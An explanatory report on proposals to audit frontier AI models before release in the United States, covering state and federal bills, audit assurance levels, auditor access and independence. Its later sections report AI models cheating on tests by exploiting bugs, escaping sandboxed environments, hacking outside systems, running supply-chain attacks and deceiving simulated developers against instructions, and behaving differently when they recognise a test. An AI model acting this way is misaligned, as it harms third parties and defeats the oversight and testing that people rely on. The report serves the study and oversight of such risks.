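# Auditing frontier AI models before release: the proposal and its political support in the United States

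## What is a pre-deployment audit of a frontier AI model?

A pre-deployment audit of a frontier AI model is an outside examination of one of the most capable AI models, and usually of the company that built it, before the company releases the model. The auditor uses material that the public never sees, such as internal test results and unredacted safety documents, to check whether the company's claims about severe dangers are accurate. Those dangers include help with making biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and models that their developers can no longer control.

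The idea of auditing AI models before release comes from other industries. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains all face stricter outside scrutiny than AI does. They argue that a developer has commercial reasons to judge its own model safe, and that the public cannot check that judgment because much of the relevant detail is confidential, often for good reason. They also cite cases in which British and American government testers found safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

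Pre-deployment audits are still mostly voluntary in the United States. Illinois has enacted the country's first law requiring large developers to hire independent auditors every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Congress has not passed, would create nationwide audit duties. Neither the Illinois law nor the bill makes a release wait for an auditor's approval, so calling their audits "pre-deployment" could be misleading.

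### Frontier models and the compute threshold

"Frontier" has no fixed meaning. Brundage and colleagues apply it to general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. That definition stays close to what people worry about, but a company planning a new model cannot use it to tell whether a law will apply, because the answer depends on how rival models score later. Lawmakers have mostly preferred to set a threshold for training computation. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and Illinois uses the same figure.

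An operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training uses an enormous number of operations to adjust the model's internal numbers (its weights) to fit the training data. The threshold is a one followed by 26 zeros. A chip that did a thousand trillion operations every second would need nearly 3,200 years to reach it, and ten thousand such chips at full speed would need a little under four months. The figure measures the total computation used to train a model, not the speed of the computers or what the finished model can do. The FRONTIER Act counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) together with the original run, so a company could not stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

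Laws use this number largely because it is convenient. A developer can estimate its computation before training starts and a regulator can check the sum afterwards, whereas the choice of capability tests is open to dispute. Brundage and colleagues accept that such proxies are easier to administer and more predictable for companies, but describe how they can fail. Developers now get better results by letting a model compute for longer while it answers, and a count of training operations doesn't include that computation. A smaller model trained on, say, specialised scientific data could also be dangerous in one field while falling far short of the threshold. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, so if better methods brought dangerous abilities within reach of smaller training runs, Congress would have to pass another law to cover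 them.

A frontier developer is a company that trains a frontier model or, under the FRONTIER Act, has started training one. Companies that only build products on somebody else's model are not frontier developers. Most of the heavier duties in the bills apply only above set levels of revenue or spending. For example, the FRONTIER Act defines "large" frontier developers as those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years.

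### Evaluation, audit and deployment

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. One recent example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI built in partnership with a federal testing office. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models. The best answered about 67% of the questions correctly, and the models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might serve a harmful purpose.

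A result like this is useful, but it doesn't show whether the company that built one of the models ran comparable tests before release, reported the bad results along with the good, or gave anyone the authority to delay the launch. An audit often includes model evaluations, but it also covers these questions about the company. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. They grade audits by four levels of assurance, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust.

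Deployment means making a model available to users outside the company that developed it. The FRONTIER Act excludes sharing a model with an outsider mainly for development or evaluation, so an auditor's access for that purpose doesn't count as deployment. Use by the developer's own staff and systems is called internal deployment. A company may use a new model for its own coding and research long before any customer sees it. An audit just before the public launch would come too late to prevent any damage or theft during that period. The engrossed text of Illinois's law, an earlier version than the one the governor signed, requires developers to describe how they review risks when they decide to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".

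### Four practices that share a name

Politicians and companies use "audit" loosely, and the word can refer to any of four quite different practices.

The most common pre-release check is the developer's own testing. A company tests its model, decides whether the results are acceptable under its safety framework (its written rules for assessing severe risks and deciding when to release), and publishes a summary. A law can require all of this without requiring anyone outside the company to examine the model. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the frontier AI laws of California and New York roughly this way, as generally requiring developers to assess their risks and disclose what they find.

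In a private audit, an independent organisation carries out the examination. The developer typically hires and pays the auditor, gives it access to records and staff under confidentiality rules, and receives a report. The auditor usually examines the company's procedures and internal controls as much as any single model.

In a government test, public employees examine the model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does this at the federal level. Since autumn 2026 its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its main tasks as making voluntary agreements with developers, assessing foreign models, and leading unclassified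 evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Some of the agreements let it test models before public release. Companies take part by choice, and CAISI, which is not a regulator, has no legal power to hold back a model that does badly. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that the center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, has no permanent leader, and has stopped publishing its research.

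Under a licensing system, an activity is forbidden until a public authority permits it, much as a drug company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. The FRONTIER Act does provide for licences, but they go to the auditors. Zweifel-Keegan also distinguished audits from licensing in *A view from DC*, writing that the draft that came before the bill relied on private audits and gave no federal agency a veto over a model's release.

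### Four questions for comparing proposals

Since the labels are so unreliable, it is better to ask of any proposal who examines, at what moment, against what standard, and who can stop a release. The answers for the four practices, with Illinois and CAISI as the American examples, are these:

| Practice | Who examines | At what moment | Against what standard | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
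| Developer's own tests | Company staff | Usually before release | The company's safety framework | The company |
| Private audit (Illinois) | An independent firm | Once a year, from 2028 | The developer's compliance | The company |
| Government test (CAISI) | Federal employees | Before or after release, by agreement | No published federal standard as of September 2026 | The company |
| Licence | A public authority | Before release | Rules with legal force | The authority |

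The standard gets the least attention in public debate, though it may matter most. An auditor can check compliance, meaning whether a company did what its own safety framework promised, but a company with lax promises can pass that check easily. An auditor can also judge adequacy, meaning whether the promises and safeguards are good enough for the danger, but this requires someone to define "good enough". The FRONTIER Act contains both kinds of check. Its test for adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two competent auditors could easily disagree about that. The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that it had finished a voluntary framework for government testing of advanced models. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it disclosed neither the document nor the testing metrics.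 CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished in September.

Only a licensing system routinely takes the decision to release a model away from the company. Governments can also give themselves the power to intervene in emergencies. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would hold that power. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours but could not suspend the model.

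### An audit without a gate, and a gate without an audit

A release gate is a rule that bars a company from deploying a model until a specified check is done or passed. Mandatory audits and release gates do not always come together, as two examples show.

Illinois requires independent audits of frontier AI developers, but a developer can release a new model before an auditor has examined it. The law, as LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises it, requires an independent audit once a year and a transparency report, written by the developer, before a new or substantially modified frontier model is deployed. Suppose a company receives its auditor's report in January 2029 and finishes a new model in March. It can publish its own account of the risks, release the model the same day, and wait until the following January for the next audit. The auditor may then find serious faults, and the company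 may well correct them, but the public may already have been using the model for ten months.

The FRONTIER Act would require large frontier developers to register before releasing a model, but would not require anyone to examine the model first. From a year after enactment, these companies could not develop, deploy or operate any frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file at the Commerce Department. The statement would list the company's names and addresses, its major owners and three contact people. One filing, renewed each year, would cover all the models the company released. The penalty for breaking the rule would be $10,000 a day, a small sum for a company that has spent at least a billion dollars on AI. The bill's licensed auditors would report at least every six months, on a schedule not tied to model releases.

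### What binds whom

The proposals also differ in legal force, which news coverage often blurs. A discussion draft has no legal force. Legislators circulate it to collect comments, as Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, did in June 2026 with their Great American AI Act. An introduced bill has a number and a committee, but it binds nobody until both chambers pass it and the president signs it, or Congress overrides his veto. Obernolte and Trahan developed the FRONTIER Act as part of their wider draft and introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees that day and no later step as of September. If it does not become law before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses, and supporters will have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats will control both chambers, by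 the count in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). An executive order takes effect without a vote, but it instructs only federal agencies, cannot rewrite a statute, and can be revoked by a later president. When President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" for "Artificial Intelligence", the order applied only to their non-statutory documents, as TechRadar noted in *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, and it kept the legal definition of AI that Congress had enacted. A statute binds companies directly, though sometimes after a delay. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act, which contains the country's first audit mandate, on 6 July 2026, but according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and its audit duty a year later.

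Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. Congress can displace all state rules on a subject, or it can set a national minimum and let stricter state laws survive, which lawyers call floor preemption. The choice matters a great deal for audits because the states have acted first. According to BillTrack50's summary, H.R. 9925 would override state laws that impose new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but would leave states their powers over consumer protection and the protection of minors. By that summary, the Illinois audit requirement is the kind of rule the bill would displace, possibly before any auditor has started work.

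## What would an auditor examine, and with what access?

Even if a law requires an audit, somebody has to decide which records the auditor reads, whom the auditor questions and which tests to run. Brundage and colleagues set out a detailed answer in January 2026. Miles Brundage, the lead author, is a former policy chief at OpenAI and co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that aims to make outside auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal" (*The Launch of AVERI*). He said in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) that AVERI is a think tank and isn't looking for audit clients. Some of his 47 co-authors have a commercial or professional interest, because they work for organisations that could win audit work, such as the evaluators METR and Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions. AVERI's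 funders include the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed a standard for insuring AI. The paper was written by people who want this industry to exist, though they are frank about what audits cannot do.

Under the proposal, the auditor would apply outside standards as well as check the company's own claims, because an auditor could confirm a claim such as "we thought about safety before deploying this system" without learning anything about how dangerous the system is.

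### Why audit the whole company?

An auditor who judges a whole company from one part of it makes what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. A developer runs many models at once, including research versions, cheaper variants and special builds for single customers. An auditor who examined only the best-known product could miss a riskier version that staff use internally with wider permissions. The company can also change how a product behaves without retraining the model, for example by connecting it to a new tool or loosening a filter, and earlier findings would then be out of date. Parts that are safe alone may be dangerous together. For example, a model may refuse a harmful request in one conversation yet help someone who splits the task across several. A company may also guard its public product well but leave the servers that store its model weights exposed. A thief who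 copied the weights could run the model without any of the company's filters.

Two incidents in 2026 support their argument. OpenAI's internal AI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic's Claude models escaped test environments that were supposed to be sealed and entered outside organisations' real systems. In both cases the harm came from the company's own testing, which an auditor of released products would have had no reason to inspect.

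The auditor would study the models, the software around them, the company's computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions. Records of chip use could expose a large undisclosed training run. The auditor would look at decision-making because it needs to know who wrote a safety document, and under what pressure, before relying on it.

Brundage and colleagues would have auditors look for four kinds of risk:

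- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks or the making of biological weapons;
- behaviour that nobody intended, including a model that escapes human control;
- theft or sabotage of models and data;
- harm that grows out of people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm.

They checked this list against the latest 300 entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered every entry except those involving other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, and those where the harm was small. It leaves out slower social changes, such as people losing skills they hand over to machines. By their reading, the frontier AI laws of California and New York do not cover the fourth kind of risk at all, so an auditor who checked only legal compliance in those states would ignore it.

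### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four grades of audit, which they call AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs and dates in the table are their rough estimates from January 2026, and the dates for the top two levels depend on heavy investment soon.

| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | Feasible from | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already feasible | All frontier AI, as a minimum |
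| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | The most advanced developers, as a near-term goal |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 | Pilots only |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 | Research, then pilots |

At AAL-1 the auditor mainly has black-box access, which means sending the model requests and studying its answers. The company also supplies several versions of the model, shows the reasoning the model writes before answering, and lets the auditor switch off the safety filters. It provides an organisation chart, some internal documents, a few interviews and signed statements from management. The auditor runs private tests and some red-teaming, which means trying to provoke dangerous behaviour as an attacker would. A typical conclusion would be that three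 weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An audit at this level would catch an obvious danger or a glaring gap in the paperwork, but it would miss an ability that appears only after skilled coaxing and anything the company chose to hide.

AAL-2 gives the auditor grey-box access, a partial view of the model's inner workings, along with samples of the training logs, records of computing use and reports of past incidents. The company also hands over its unredacted safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The auditor interviews staff in several departments and repeats some of the company's tests to see whether it reported the results honestly. The auditor also checks for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly in a test, and confirms that the model on sale is the one examined.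 An auditor at this level should notice sloppy work, cherry-picked results and policies that staff ignore. But the auditor sees only samples, and assumes that they are representative and that the company is not actively lying, so a secret training run could go unnoticed.

An AAL-3 auditor stays for years and may examine any system, document or decision, with white-box access to the model's weights and architecture. Automated monitors track changes in how models behave and how the company uses its chips, and the auditor reviews major decisions as executives make them. At this level, the company can't pay the auditor, and an oversight body reads the unredacted reports. Such an audit should catch most concealment, including any large undisclosed training run, unless somebody has tampered with the monitors or the chips, or several parties have colluded.

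AAL-4 is for readers who assume the company will cheat if it can. Several audit teams with no ties to one another would inspect sites without warning, test hardware for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. The company's systems would keep logs that nobody could alter unnoticed. An entirely new method of evasion might still succeed. Brundage and colleagues borrow this standard from arms control and suggest it could one day help verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

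The proposal would apply AAL-2 to the companies closest to the state of the art, for instance any that had, within the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the best. That is a sensible place to start, but for now audits of the most powerful developers would protect the public much better from carelessness than from fraud.

Recent arrangements go further than AAL-2 in some ways. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those its own risk staff have, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Brundage and colleagues had suggested embedding auditors like this as a simple way to monitor continuously. Anthropic still withholds customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture, and withholding the architecture details is enough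 to keep the arrangement below AAL-3. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, giving them some of the internal resources that its researchers use. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

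### How an audit proceeds

The auditor and the company first agree on a contract that specifies which risks and systems the audit will cover and at what assurance level. Brundage and colleagues insist that the auditor must be free to choose the tests and to widen the inquiry after finding something unexpected. A narrow scope would let a company appear to keep its promises while the auditor never reached the real problem.

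The auditor next needs a list of claims specific enough to be proven false. For example, thezvi quotes a description of Apollo's work at OpenAI, in which Apollo will check whether training gave models any incentive to subvert their developers' controls, whether strong tests can provoke such subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. These claims depend on one another, since a lack of detected attempts during internal use is weak evidence if the monitors are poor.

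The auditor also needs a standard to judge against, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no generally accepted and detailed one exists. Auditors have to assemble criteria from the company's own policies, the law and good industry practice. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says an international network of government testing bodies has completed its first best-practice guidance for outside evaluators. This should at least make their tests easier to compare. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm developers' claims, add independent methods and supplement their expertise "where appropriate", which leaves much to the developer's discretion.

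Once the claims are settled, the auditor reads documents such as board minutes, approval emails, incident reports and logs of the company's own tests, then asks staff whether events happened as recorded. The records have to date from the time of the decision, because a company could otherwise write a justification afterward. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, warns that oversight begins too late without such records.

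Interviews work only if staff feel safe to speak. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for what the company called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an auditor would have to take seriously one dismissed employee's statement that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

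To test the model, the auditor needs a version with its safeguards on, to see what customers could do with it, and another with them off, to see what a thief or a successful attacker could do. The company has to agree not to keep the test questions or train on them, since the auditor would learn very little from testing a model that had already seen them. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov, AVERI's director of standards, said that evaluators usually test the model, developers fix the problems, and evaluators test it again before the company decides whether to release it.

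In the security review, specialists try to break into the company under agreed rules and work out whether an outsider or a disloyal employee could copy the model weights. A separate firm may do this work, but the lead auditor should see its findings, because otherwise both investigations could miss a weakness.

The auditor then sends the company a draft. The company may correct factual errors and add evidence, and the auditor records and answers the company's objections. Under the plan Brundage and colleagues propose, the final report gives the scope, the assurance level, the conclusions with reasons, and any recommended repairs. It also lists what the auditor could not examine. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it. The board, and in some cases a regulator, receives the full text. Everyone else gets a summary that the auditor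 confirms is fair.

Current practice varies most in the rules on publication. Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluator, according to Infobae. Those in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. METR, the only evaluator in the highest tier, does not, though Anthropic can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

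Auditing would continue after release. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions each conclusion depends on, such as a particular model version and filter setting. The conclusion would lapse when those conditions change. Auditors would review slow-changing matters like company culture once or twice a year and return after a new release or a serious incident. Automated monitors would track settings that change from day to day.

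### An illustrative ten-week audit

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a model at the start of week 11 and hires an auditor to work at AAL-2.

| Week | What the auditor asks for |
|---|---|
| 1 | A list of every model version in use, inside and outside the company, and the company's safety framework |
| 2 | The safety case for the new model, and the exact claims that the company will stand behind |
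| 3 | Internal test results with full logs, including tests that the company left out of its summary |
| 4 | Committee minutes, approval emails and reports of past incidents |
| 5 | Private interviews with safety, security and product staff |
| 6 | The near-final model, with its safeguards on and off |
| 7 | The product as customers will receive it, through every sales channel |
| 8 | Permission to attack the systems that store the model weights |
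| 9 | The company's reply to the draft findings, and any repaired system |
| 10 | Signed confirmation of the final settings, and the company's redaction requests |

One claim from week 2 is that a filter stops at least 99 in 100 attempts to get help with biological weapons. In week 7 the auditor sends 5,000 such requests through the consumer app, and 20 get past the filter, well under the 50 that the claim allows. The auditor then sends 5,000 through the channel for business customers, and 350 get past. The company had loosened the business filter after laboratories complained about blocked questions, and never retested it.

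The auditor tells the company at once. The company can repair the business filter, launch only the consumer app, postpone the whole release, or go ahead and accept a report that records a failed claim. The auditor can't make this choice. Here the company tightens the filter, and in week 9 the auditor sends 5,000 new requests, of which 25 get through. The requests have to be new because engineers may have tuned the filter to the old ones. The report describes both the repair and the original failure, since readers will want to know that the company had vouched for a channel it hadn't tested.

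If the fault had appeared in week 10, the auditor would have had no time to retest and could honestly have concluded only that the claim was unconfirmed. Time pressure like this is normal. Brundage and colleagues report that outside evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks with a model and often get only days, whereas certification in aviation takes months. Two months after launch, the invented company connects its model to a new tool that can search scientific databases. Under the audit report's terms, the finding on biological weapons lapses until the auditor has tested the model with the tool.

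### Lessons from older kinds of auditing

Financial auditing shows that outsiders can examine a company's most sensitive records without ruining it, but it also shows how auditors fail. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so the firm was partly checking arrangements it had helped design. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The board's inspectors still find auditors following checklists and missing larger problems. Auditors also promise only reasonable assurance, but many people believe a clean audit rules out fraud. Printing the assurance level on every AI audit should reduce that misunderstanding, provided that politicians and journalists don't report "passed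 at AAL-1" as "safe".

Aviation shows the risk of letting companies certify their own products. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. By then the regulator had delegated so much authority that Boeing was certifying 96% of the aircraft's parts. In internal surveys of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator, 39% reported undue pressure from managers and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. The regulator had also lost some of the expertise it needed to question Boeing's work. An AI auditor who understood less than the developer's engineers would have much the same problem.

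Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own computer systems, have learned to distrust checklists and to search for combinations of small weaknesses. A successful break-in proves the defences are too weak, but a failed attempt doesn't prove they are strong, because a hostile government could bring far greater resources. The same is true of most tests in an AI audit.

Brundage and colleagues want every frontier developer to take part because one reckless AI company could damage trust in careful ones, as happened with Chinese milk producers. In 2008 contaminated baby formula put thousands of Chinese infants in hospital, and buyers distrusted Chinese milk in general for at least a decade.

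### Can an auditor be independent of the company that pays?

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a more lenient one next time. Brundage and colleagues would ban fees that depend on the audit's result, stop auditors from selling consulting to the same client, and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditors and developers. They would also limit the share of an auditor's income that comes from one client. Other fields often set this limit at 10% or 15%, but an AI auditor might be unable to meet it because there are so few frontier developers.

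They concede that these rules don't go far enough, because an auditor may still soften a report in the hope of getting more work. They would prefer that someone else pay the auditor, perhaps insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or the whole industry through a levy. But they don't recommend any of these options because there is too little evidence, and they ask for progress by the end of 2026.

That date has nearly arrived, and progress has been uneven. Anthropic is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide. But it named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture's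 role at Anthropic is hard to reconcile with that principle or with the lesson of Enron.

The appeal of paying for audits through insurers is that insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, but only up to the limit of the policy. An insurer therefore has good reason to care about a model that deletes a customer's files, and much less reason to distinguish between a disaster that kills a thousand people and one that kills a million. Brundage and colleagues themselves think insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing it.

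Even if someone else paid the auditor, the company would still control access. As late as 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over whole reports. One source said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed within days. That change, over three days, is encouraging, but the company could reverse it just as quickly. The proposed safeguards are sound but limited, and the objection largely stands until a law or regulator sets the terms for both payment and access.

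### Are there enough qualified auditors?

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. The six researchers at Anthropic would therefore be from about an eighth to more than a quarter of METR's staff, and METR has also agreed to work at OpenAI.

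Six people may be too few even for one company. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents and to leave some things unread. Large banks, by comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure.

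Brundage and colleagues reply that an auditor doesn't need to be an expert in everything. A lead auditor could hire specialists in biology or computer security, large accounting firms could team up with small AI evaluators, and universities could supply trained researchers. They think broad coverage is probably achievable at the lower assurance levels, but not at the higher ones. They also prefer private auditors under public supervision to a government audit service, partly because agencies struggle to match private salaries.

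This is convincing for reviewing documents and testing ordinary computer security, where an industry already exists, but less so for judging whether a model is hiding its abilities. Few people can do that, and many of the most skilled work for the developers or own shares in them. In what seems a fair compromise, the paper would let such people assist with narrow technical tasks if they disclose their interests, but would bar anyone with a direct stake in a company from leading its audit.

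A legal duty to audit does not reliably create good auditors either. New York City required bias audits of automated hiring tools, but the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found only around 20 employers that had completed and published one. It partly blamed the law's design, because employers could keep using a tool that the audit had found to be biased. Frontier developers are much fewer than employers and easier to monitor, but audits without consequences would be just as poor a basis for a new auditing profession.

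### Does deep access create a security risk?

An auditor who can examine model weights or safety weaknesses can also leak them. To reduce this risk, Brundage and colleagues suggest precautions including background checks, company-owned laptops, work on company premises, and dividing sensitive material so that no single auditor sees all of it. Firms considering a merger already let small, isolated teams read each other's secrets. For audits up to AAL-2, these precautions are a persuasive answer, because a developer already trusts many of its own employees with such material, and a few vetted outsiders under similar controls should add little risk.

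The higher levels depend on technology that isn't ready. Running tests inside sealed hardware would hide the weights from the auditor and the questions from the company. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only with small systems not in commercial use. A zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method, would let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing anything else, but it still needs too much computing power to be practical for frontier models.

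Some of the precautions that companies want would also weaken the audit. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion included having employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Staff may be less candid with a colleague in the room, and the company could learn what the tests contain. The ban would worsen the shortage of auditors and lose one of the main benefits of using outsiders, who can compare developers and spread good practice between them.

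Protecting trade secrets can also hide bad news, because the facts a rival would most like to know often show how dangerous a model is. Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, as thezvi quotes it, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from a report, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing and roughly how much it mattered, but they still couldn't judge the evidence.

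## How much can testing before release reveal?

Even an auditor with good access depends on tests that are hard to interpret. A model that fails a test of ability may be more capable than the testers managed to show. Tests of how a model tends to behave are even harder to interpret, because it may behave well a thousand times and badly the next, or behave differently when it recognises a test.

### Testing what a model can do

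When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, its estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it scored cheating. METR was measuring the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task ruled out. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success raised the horizon above 270 hours. Leaving out the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

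METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol's capacity for AI self-improvement fell short of "Critical", OpenAI's highest risk level, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgment seems sensible, but it relied partly on the developer's own numbers. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. OpenAI's review had not changed METR's conclusions, but METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

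Sol is not unusual: AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. No scoring rule solves the problem. Testers who count cheating as success may credit the model with skills it lacks, but counting it as failure ignores the model's skill at getting around tests, which is itself worrying in cybersecurity.

Capability tests can also go out of date quickly. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 attempts. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The older GPT-6 Astra succeeded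 in every run it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

AISI's caveats suggest that its results could be too high or too low. It had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a set-up error gave the models an easier starting position than AISI intended. But a bigger budget or some human guidance might have improved the results, so AISI treats them as a minimum. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards, on 3 September, almost three months before AISI published these results on its abilities. OpenAI's own tests had placed the model at the Critical level for cybersecurity before release, but pre-release testing had not established the extent of the danger.

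### AISI's simulation of GPT-6 Astra

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI also tested whether the model would attack targets outside a cybersecurity exercise without being asked to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, explains the design. AISI gave Astra difficult exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system.

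GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of test runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra also invented identities to deceive simulated developers. For these tests, AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such activity.

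The system card gives a lower figure for Astra, 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card, so the two figures may come from different sets of runs, but neither account explains the gap. The card also reports a second version of the test, in which the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly and Astra attacked in only 2 of 500 runs. Clear instructions evidently prevent most but not all of this behaviour, and a customer may not think to give them. In a sample of the riskiest runs, Astra always considered what it was allowed to do, and often went ahead anyway.

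OpenAI's own tests had suggested that Astra was the safer model. One test placed a decoy target, or honeypot, near some very hard hacking problems. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. In AISI's test, which also used hard problems and forbidden targets, Astra appeared less safe than Sol. OpenAI acknowledges that its honeypot result "provides limited evidence about other tasks". The disagreement is a good argument for outside testing, since anyone who saw only OpenAI's test would have misjudged how Astra behaves elsewhere.

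### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, so the result may be a poor guide to ordinary use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the runs it does not recognise as tests and never in those it does. If it recognises half of the tests, testers will measure a failure rate of 1%. If it recognises all of them, they will measure zero, even though the rate in ordinary use is still 2%.

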